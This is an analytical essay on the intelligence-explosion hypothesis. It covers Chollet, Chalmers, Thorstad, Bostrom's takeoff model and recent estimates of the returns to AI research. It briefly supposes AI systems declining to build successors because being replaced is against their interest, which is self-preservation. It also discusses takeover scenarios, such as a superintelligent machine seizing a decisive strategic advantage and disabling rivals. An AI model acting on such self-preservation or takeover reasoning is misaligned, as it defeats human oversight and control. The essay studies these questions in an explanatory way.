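François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the original ARC test, made a different objection in a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that general intelligence doesn't exist, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that human intelligence is mostly stored outside the brain, in civilisation, and that our environment currently limits it. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he added that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than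 itself, so a single brain clearly can't do it.

The argument from billions of brains is weak. Nearly all of those people lived before computers existed, and hardly any of them were trying to design an intelligence. In 1900 one could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever build an aeroplane. A single brain may also be the wrong comparison, because AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing and thousands of copies of one system can work together.

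Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum reply to his essay, argues that this average includes completely random universes, where nothing could behave intelligently, and that a superintelligence would only have to outperform people in this universe.

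Chollet's point about the environment is harder to answer. However clever AI researchers are, they learn which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments take time.

### Faster thinking and slow experiments

Some versions of the argument rely on speed. In 1996 Yudkowsky supposed that each doubling of computing speed takes researchers two years of work. If the researchers are computer programs, the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. This growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after four years.

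Walsh replied that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a virtual world whose inhabitants run faster and faster along with everything around them. They would notice no difference, except that the world outside would seem to slow down. If only the inhabitants speed up, they get more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions. But they also get less new information for each hour of thought, and there may be a limit to what they can work out from it. For example, a doctor who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait five years to find out how many patients survived that long.

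Chalmers answered the worry about speed by imagining a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought such a being would be very close to AI++, however it did this. That is convincing for the physics, but most of the project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and thinking faster would not get those built in a second.

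Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps create. He showed that progress can't become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, progress stays finite at any given date, however quickly the improvements grow. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but Ord expects that any such period would probably end once the generation time could shrink no further.

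Whether anyone experienced this as an explosion would also depend on the generation time. The 49 gains of 10% would take about 25 years if each generation took six months, and less than a year if each took a week. Chalmers allowed decades for the step to AI++, so either pace would fit his argument.

Researchers who model this process often measure the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work a given amount of compute can do. Ord says they are really describing an "efficiency explosion", in which the same compute does the work of more and more researchers without any of them becoming more intelligent. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which efficiency gains alone, which only add researchers of the same ability, can't cause an explosion.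 The returns to research must be high enough in both efficiency and capability to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and strong returns in one can't make up for weak returns in the other.

### How much room there is above us

An intelligence explosion also requires room for intelligence to increase. In tic-tac-toe, nobody can do better than perfect play, however intelligent they are. Hutter considered whether intelligence in general might also have an upper limit. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had devised a formula that scores every possible agent between 0 and 1. The top score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer could run.

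Whether a maximum score rules out an explosion depends partly on the scale we use. If the maximum is 1, we can convert each score I to 1/(1 − I). Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 then become 100 and 1,000, and the scale has no upper limit, though the agents themselves haven't changed. The important question is whether the remaining improvement would make a large practical difference, as a tiny advantage can when agents compete. Hutter doubted that people are near the top but said he couldn't rule it out.

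Walsh, too, thought there might be limits, from physics or from the complexity of intelligence. He saw no reason to think that people are close to such a limit, or that it must be far above them. Chalmers argued in 2010 that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. This seems right, and we can check it in a few narrow areas. Computers now play chess and Go far better than any person, so people were well below the maximum at those games.

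Finally, Walsh argued that some problems grow in difficulty faster than computers can improve. Suppose a courier wants the shortest route through 20 addresses and checks every possible order. Adding one more address multiplies the number of routes by 21, so a computer twice as fast can't handle the extra address in the same time. Some other problems can't be solved by any program. But people face these limits too, and delivery companies manage with routes that are nearly the shortest. AI++ would have to be far better than people at such problems, but it wouldn't have to solve them perfectly.

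### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI might approach human intelligence. He objects to the claim that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was thousands of times greater. Fast growth often stops. A 1960 model of world population, based on growth up to then, implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. He therefore thinks that sustained explosive growth is implausible from the start and that its defenders need very strong evidence.

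One reason Thorstad gives is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, $1 billion of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry spent far more on research as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

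Ideas are getting harder to find, but better AI can also increase the number of researchers looking for them. Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and also doubles the number of AI researchers that the available compute can run. Every doubling then takes the same time. Progress would accelerate if each doubling took only one and a half times as much research as the last, and slow down if it took three times as much. So we can't tell from declining research productivity alone whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

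Thorstad also warned about bottlenecks. If an AI system could speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but could not speed up the last tenth, the whole process could become at most ten times faster. Many parts of AI development, such as building chip factories and generating electricity, may be hard to speed up. This is a strong objection to the idea that superintelligence could arrive in a weekend, but a weaker one to the explosion claim in general, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one.

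Finally, he argued that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, compute grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. This comparison also depends on the choice of scale. Every extra 400 rating points in chess or Go multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence. For the explosion claim, the obvious candidate is how much faster AI research goes when a better AI system does it.

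Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have mostly responded by making weaker claims. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. They think the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety, though they also argue that the strong version is plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

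Chalmers originally defended something close to this weaker claim. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers would have been satisfied with that growth. Thorstad doubts that even this rate would last, but claiming that it would is much less extraordinary than claiming that intelligence would grow to infinity.

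Davidson's co-author also argued online about whether copies of an AI would be as useful as additional human researchers. The co-author imagined duplicating a talented researcher called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original. A critic replied that a few Avas would be very useful, but a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points are reasonable, but we can't tell from either how useful the thousandth copy would be.

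### Defeaters, including a decision not to proceed

Even if AI systems could design ever better successors, they might never do so. Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances such as nuclear war or an energy shortage, and motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to create such systems or active efforts to prevent their creation.

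Chalmers admitted that the line between a situational defeater and a lack of ability is blurry. If chip factories can't get enough electricity, we could say that the shortage defeated an intelligence explosion, or that AI never had the ability to produce one. The choice doesn't affect whether AI++ arrives, but it does affect whether his conclusion is true, because he claimed only that there will be AI++ absent defeaters.

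He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. Governments might ban the research, or companies might lose interest. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, because people had designed them that way or because they saw that being replaced was not in their interest. Ord lists milder restrictions, such as a limit on monthly capability gains or compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

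Such a decision may be hard to keep in force. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government would try to prevent AI+, they agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then get there first. Hutter also considered disinclination the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one, and compared stopping AI research to the slow politics of climate change. Chalmers thought that the first AI+ could be enough to defeat any ban if it wanted to build better AI, but that existing AI+ systems might be able to stop a later one.

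### What argument can settle

Argument can largely support the second premise, that human-level AI will lead to AI+. If people create human-level AI by a method they can improve, and human intelligence isn't the highest possible, AI+ should follow, but this doesn't establish how long it will take. Similarly, for the first premise, there is a good case that AI is possible in principle, but not that it will arrive by any particular date.

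The third premise depends on whether a better AI researcher will speed up AI research by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. We can't work this out from the concept of intelligence, so we would have to measure how quickly AI research gets harder, how much of it has to wait for experiments and factories, and how much thousands of copies of an AI researcher add to one another's work. Whether people will choose to stop is a political question, which we can't answer from Chalmers's argument or these measurements.

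## Bostrom's account in Superintelligence

Chalmers's argument leads from human-level AI to superintelligence, but leaves open how long the transition takes and who is in control afterwards. Bostrom (2014) took up both questions in *Superintelligence*. He thought that who ends up in control depends heavily on how long the transition takes. If one machine goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, nobody else has time to build a rival. If it takes thirty years, there will probably be many such machines with different owners. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had picked up too many meanings. He also warned in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

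### Routes and forms

Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, better biological brains (for instance, through selecting embryos), implants that connect brains to computers, and better networks and organisations. He expected machines to reach it first. Genetic selection takes effect only once the children grow up, and he thought implants were an unlikely source of superintelligence. People's combined efforts to organise themselves better raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

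Superintelligence could take three forms. A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulated student could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, at least in a subject that needs no laboratory. A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and as far above it as human minds are above those of elephants or chimpanzees. This form is the hardest to picture because nobody has experienced it.

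Bostrom thought the differences between the three forms of superintelligence matter less than they seem to, because any one of them could eventually develop the technology to make the other two. The speed form starts from a mind that can already do engineering, so Walsh's point that a faster dog still can't play chess doesn't apply to it.

### How long a takeoff lasts

Bostrom calls the climb from human level to superintelligence the takeoff. It begins when a machine matches a typical adult who has access to the information and technology of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", which is far beyond the combined intellectual ability of everyone alive today. He distinguished takeoffs by how long they last:

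- A **slow** takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments can negotiate treaties, train experts and replace policies that fail.
- A **moderate** takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond with the institutions they already have, but there is little time to build new ones.
- A **fast** takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and the outcome depends on preparations people made beforehand.

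Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, described an intelligence explosion that takes weeks or hours, but allowed that the transition might be more gradual. In the book, he considered a moderate or fast takeoff more likely than a slow one, but said he couldn't rule it out.

The start of a takeoff is hard to date because today's systems are well above a typical adult at some intellectual tasks, such as solving mathematics problems, and below one at others, such as testing a real-time video game. If the takeoff began when language models could do most short written tasks about as well as an ordinary adult, probably in 2023 or 2024, it has already lasted too long to count as fast. It could still speed up and finish quickly, a possibility Bostrom allowed for.

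### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's analysis of takeoff speed rests on one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom admitted that the equation is only qualitative until somebody says how to measure the two quantities. It also can't be wrong, since it effectively defines recalcitrance as the effort divided by the progress it produces. The interesting claims are about how effort and recalcitrance will change as AI improves.

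If both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. The picture changes when the system works on itself, because its effort then grows with its intelligence. In the simplest case the system supplies all the effort, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is a constant, k. The equation becomes

dI/dt = I/k

and its solution is exponential growth, I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the intelligence at the start. If k is 12 months, intelligence doubles about every 8.3 months for as long as k stays the same.

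Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Setting recalcitrance to 1/I gives

dI/dt = I²

The solution is I = 1/(T − t), where T depends on the starting level. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at time T.

Bostrom worked through a version of the second case in which people contribute too. Outside researchers supply a constant effort, which by itself doubles the system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing. The system's own contribution is negligible at first but eventually equals that of all the researchers combined. He calls this point the **crossover**, because from then on the system is responsible for most of its own improvement. The table compares what happens after the crossover with what would have happened if the system had never contributed.

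| Capability, relative to the crossover | Months after crossover, outside effort only | Months after crossover, with the system's own effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 36 | 12.2 |
| 10 times | 60 | 15.5 |
| 100 times | 120 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 times | 179 | 17.97 |

In the last column, capability becomes infinite after exactly 18 months. Bostrom noted that physical limits would stop the process before then, and he offered both cases only as illustrations.

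The second illustration assumes that computing improved at its historical pace while research effort stayed constant. Thorstad's figures on transistors show that the industry needed about eighteen times as much research to keep the doublings coming. Correcting for this changes Bostrom's result little. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If effort grew eighteenfold, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense still fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. A system that supplied its own effort would still reach infinite capability, only somewhat later.

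The weaker assumption is that a system with twice the capability supplies twice the research effort. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much chip design. The assumption is more plausible for AI, since better systems can take over more of the research, but we can't work out from the equation how much research effort a given gain in capability adds. Some doubt also remains about whether more effort reliably brings faster progress. According to Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and how fast it then improves.

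### Why improvement might become easier

Bostrom thought recalcitrance could drop around human level for three reasons.

The first concerns algorithms. Programmers might lack one key insight for years, and once somebody found it, the system could jump from below human level to far above it. We might also misjudge differences in intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that people see a huge gap between a village idiot and Einstein, although the two are close together on any scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI might therefore look stupid for decades and then pass through the whole human range in about a month.

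The second reason is content, or what a system knows rather than how it learns. Bostrom imagined an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads so much faster that it could master everything in the Library of Congress within weeks. He called an unused resource like the library's text an **overhang**.

The third reason is that by the time somebody writes human-level software, there may be enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies of it, or to run it much faster than a brain. A program that needs only an ordinary PC could run on thousands of them for a million dollars.

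These are reasons to expect a one-time jump rather than an explosion, since an AI can gain the contents of a library only once. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, the page for this chapter in Grace's online reading group, objected in 2014 that both overhangs are one-off events and have probably been used up already. For content, this has largely proved correct. Language models learned to understand text by reading a large part of the internet, so there was no great unread library left for them once they became competent.

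How easily a project could add hardware is less clear. Bostrom recognised that the first human-level system might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, and that nobody could cheaply build a thousand times as many. Companies have trained their best models in enormous data centres. But training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same machines to run a great many copies.

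Recalcitrance could also rise. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI might hit a wall because the complexity of the problems grows exponentially. Bengio thought people may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their larger brains. On this view, computers might one day be as smart as people and know far more, without being smarter in any deeper way. Such a wall might resemble the one in weather forecasting, where small errors in today's measurements grow until they make the forecast useless, and each extra day of useful prediction is much harder to gain than the last. A superintelligence planning decades ahead in politics or business would have the same problem, but it could still beat human planners if its forecasts were better than theirs.

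### One project or many

A project has a **decisive strategic advantage** if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to dominate the world completely. It could then suppress its rivals and form a **singleton**, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a tyrant, a dominant AI, or a democratic world government. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the first premise of the book's main argument is that superintelligence is coming, and the second is that some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

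To estimate how big a lead might be, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb and satellite launches. The slower superpower was between one month and five years behind. With a lag like that, a fast takeoff would probably be over before a rival began its own, but several projects could go through a slow takeoff at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

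The shape of the takeoff matters as well as its length. In one of Bostrom's examples, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months after the leader. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the crossover. The leader could use those three months to disable the rival.

The leader might not do so. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and both Bertrand Russell and von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike to preserve it. The US government instead proposed handing nuclear technology to an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom suggested that people in such a position hold back because they dislike gambling everything, they fear betrayal by their fellow conspirators, and conquest is very expensive. A superintelligent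 machine might have none of these worries. With a large enough lead, it might also disarm everyone without killing anybody, or persuade them to disarm themselves.

So far the leading AI developers have stayed fairly close together. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google took about a year to release models that were clearly as good. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one with similar scores and let anyone download it. A lead on a single test can still be large, as Anthropic's was on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. Release dates also don't show which unreleased models companies are using internally.

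These gaps of four months to a year are well within Bostrom's historical range. They are evidence against a win by a lone hacker or small secret team, which he couldn't rule out, but they don't show that nobody will gain a decisive advantage. On his timetable, even a four-month lag would be too long, because the rival would be eight months into its takeoff when the leader finished, still a month short of the crossover. If the stretch after the crossover took three years instead of three months, the same rival would have passed the crossover long before the leader finished. The speed of takeoff after the crossover therefore matters more than the current gaps between companies.

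Bostrom's more recent advice also assumes that takeoff will not be too fast. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration, and contrasts it with the precautionary stance of the 2014 book. The article's title sums up the policy as "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth". The slow stage requires time between the arrival of very capable AI and the point where people can no longer control what happens. A takeoff of months or years might leave that time, but one of minutes would not.

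### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought it could, because he believed intelligence depends on a fairly small number of deep insights. He argued that if a machine had those insights and could rewrite its own code, the benefits would stay with that machine, and it might go from one laboratory's project to the most powerful thing on Earth in weeks or even hours.

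Hanson accepted that change could be very fast. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer times and every 909 years under farming, and that it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would mean an economy that doubles about every two weeks. But Hanson expected such growth to be spread across many firms and countries. He thought progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which different groups make and then sell to each other or copy.

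Hanson made the same objection to the book in a 2014 post that Brundage quotes. He wrote that intelligence is just a name for doing well at many mental tasks using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He therefore couldn't see how one project could improve vastly faster than everyone else.

Language models provide some evidence for each side. A single, fairly simple learning method has produced systems that can handle law, chemistry and verse, which is easier to explain by a few deep insights than by thousands of separate modules. But those systems needed an enormous stock of knowledge that people had written down. Several companies also use much the same method, read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. So far, the record favours Hanson on whether one project will leave the others behind. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his prediction was about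 machines that do most of the work of improving themselves, which the record doesn't cover.

### Horses, wages and owners

If no project takes over, what happens to people will depend on markets and laws. Bostrom devoted a chapter to this case, based on a scenario he associates with Hanson, in which digital minds are cheap, regulation is light and property rights are strong.

Bostrom compared workers to horses, as the economist Wassily Leontief had in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). Leontief expected people to lose their place as the most important factor in production, as tractors had displaced horses on farms. Bostrom pointed out that technology first made horses more valuable, because a horse gets more done with a plough or a carriage. Cars and tractors then did the work without the horse. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915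 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of the unwanted ones to meatpackers. So although machines have raised wages since the Industrial Revolution, they won't necessarily always do so.

The number of American horses later recovered to just under 10 million, mostly because people had become rich enough to ride for pleasure. Bostrom thought a preference for human performers or handmade goods might similarly keep some people in work.

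For everyone else, wages would fall to the cost of a machine that does the same job. If a machine can do an accountant's work for a dollar a day, few clients will pay a human accountant more. Bostrom expected this cost to fall far below what a person needs to live on. When he wrote, about 70% of the world's income went to workers and 30% to the owners of capital. If machines did all the work, nearly all of it would go to the owners.

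People have an advantage over horses because they can own capital and vote. An intelligence explosion would make the world's total income soar, so even small savings could turn into a fortune. But many people have no savings. Even in rich countries like Denmark and Sweden, about 30% of the population reported debts larger than their assets. Governments could provide for them through taxes. Bostrom calculated that paying seven billion people $90,000 a year each would have cost ten times the world's annual output when he wrote. After two centuries of growth at the twentieth century's rate, it would cost about 3% of output, and an explosion could bring that much growth far sooner.

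Bostrom was less optimistic about what would happen once digital minds began to multiply. A human population takes decades to double, but a population of programs could double in minutes until it had filled every available computer. If the economy grew tenfold while the number of minds grew a hundredfold, average income would fall by nine tenths. Thomas Malthus described this situation in 1798, arguing that population grows until most people can barely survive. Owners who didn't have to share their wealth with the newcomers could escape this poverty, but human owners might still fall behind. Unless people could trust machines to invest for them, the machines would probably earn higher returns on their own capital and end up owning almost everything. Total human wealth could still grow if the whole economy grew fast enough.

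All of this assumes that the machines respect human property. Bostrom credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that they might have to do so for a very long time. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, a person who hopes to live another 50 years needs its property laws to survive 50,000 years of its politics. Even if the risk of a catastrophic upheaval were 0.01% in each of those years, the chance of at least one would be more than 99%.

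## Whether research gets harder faster than AI researchers multiply

Bostrom's equation divides research effort by difficulty but gives no way of measuring either. More recent work on the explosion claim combines them in a single number, which researchers can try to estimate from the history of AI. Research that AI does on itself keeps speeding up if the number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

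### The returns to research effort

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Let I be all the research that has gone into the software so far, counted in researcher-years. The model assumes that

A = I^r

so r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times A doubles whenever I doubles. Suppose a field has used 1,000 researcher-years. If r is 2, another 1,000 will make its software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it will take another 3,000 to make the software just twice as efficient.

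While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, the number of researchers is proportional to A, so each time A doubles, the amount of research done per month doubles too. But each doubling also needs more research than the last. To double A, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes

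2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long.

If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last and takes about 35% longer. If r is 1.5, each needs about 1.6 times as much research and takes about 21% less time. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take only about 4.8 times as long as the first. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Improvement in efficiency | Years if r = 0.7 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 1.5 |
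|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 times | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| About 1,000 times | 27 | 5 | 2.18 |
| About a million times | 548 | 10 | 2.40 |
| Infinite | never | never | 2.42 |

The bottom right entry is impossible because every task takes some minimum amount of computing, however good the program, and chips can run only so fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must therefore fall below 1 eventually, though nobody knows how much progress is possible first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and a co-author, assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion after AI takes over the research. Effective compute in AI training, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency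 of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the assumed improvement equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

A limit that far away would make little difference to the timetable. When r is 1.5, software with no limit would reach a millionfold improvement only about nine days before its improvement became infinite. The limit determines how good the software gets before progress levels off.

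### Estimating r from past progress

If research and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, r is roughly the ratio of their growth rates. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published the best-known measurements of research productivity. They found the eighteenfold fall for chips that Thorstad cites, and a fall in farming too.

r can be high even when research productivity falls as much as it did for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5. Even so, chip progress didn't explode, because extra transistors didn't turn into extra chip designers. Bloom's team measured research by spending, which includes equipment, but as Chan and colleagues note, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on the returns to labour alone, which are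 lower.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for AI software in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

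To measure research labour, they counted the people who had published in each field. This misses outsiders whose ideas helped, such as a language researcher whose method worked on images. A wider definition of the field would include them, but also people who contributed nothing. Either mistake distorts r if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest. Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and they recommend experiments as the best way to improve on them.

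The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years in which companies were using more and more compute, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is far better than its predecessors when there is plenty of compute but only slightly better when there is little. Such improvements might be rarer if the stock of chips were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use tools, which biases them downward.

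The estimates also measure efficiency in training AI, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on efficiency in running it. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both. On the evidence, r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, but the evidence is too weak for a confident forecast.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. The 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their average r across the three fields was about 1.39. Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. They calculated that after full automation each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and that after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

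For this to happen, AI would have to do all the research, r would have to stay at its estimated level, and nothing else could hold up progress. The result also depends on how much more research gets done when the number of researchers doubles. The formula above assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, so if r is 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that they do about 2.6 times as much. Most models in this literature assume that they do at most twice as much, since some will duplicate each other's work. With r and the length of the first doubling unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if twice as many researchers did twice as much, and nearly four years if they did only 1.4 times as much.

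But the calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate the possible size of this new workforce from the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that AI systems generate. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and AI systems used about 500,000 on a research task lasting up to eight hours. If an AI researcher as good as a human expert needed the same number for a day's work, and each token took no more compute than today, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them. A tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

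An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but a jump like this could still produce a large burst of progress before it fades. If r is 0.7 and automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast, the first doubling of software efficiency takes about two weeks, and each later one takes 35% longer than the last. Progress would take almost a year to slow to today's pace. By then the software would be about 200 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken nearly three years at today's pace.

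### Experiments that need compute

Researchers with more ideas need more compute to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for running AI researchers, compute for their experiments, and compute for training the next system. A shortage of any of these, or of data or human labour, could slow progress.

How much experiments matter depends on whether thinking can replace them. A researcher who plans carefully might need one experiment where a careless researcher needs five. In that case, thinking and the compute used for experiments are what economists call substitutes. If they are complements, extra researchers don't help once all the compute is in use, just as an airline gains nothing from hiring more pilots when every plane already has a crew.

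Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that the possibility of an explosion depends on whether thinking and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, an explosion is possible when r is above 1. If they are complements, a fixed stock of compute limits how much research even an unlimited number of AI researchers can do, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu considered this implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

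Whitfill and Wu tested whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they responded to the change in relative prices, with values above 1 meaning that compute and labour are substitutes and values below 1 meaning that they are complements. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion.

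They then assumed that an experiment is useful only if it is nearly as large as the company's best model. Models grew so quickly that an experiment of this size became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are worthless without extra experiments.

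Neither estimate is reliable. The data included only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures didn't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, makes the number of full-size experiments the same in every year. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

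The open question is how large an experiment has to be. If small experiments are enough, better software reduces the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. But if companies use the better software to train more capable models, and experiments have to grow with those models, each experiment will keep using the same share of a company's compute. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. Small experiments may still miss what works only at large scale.

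Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also considers an intermediate case, in which thinking and compute are mild complements. In his example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That would still fit two and a half years of advances at today's pace into a month. Without more compute, progress would then slow down as ideas became harder to find.

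### Retraining and data

A better algorithm adds to the number of AI researchers only after somebody builds it into a working system, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, added a fixed delay to the r model. With any delay, progress stays finite at every date, in line with Ord's result about generation times, but it can still be extremely fast. If r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the running total of doublings eventually doubles about every six months.

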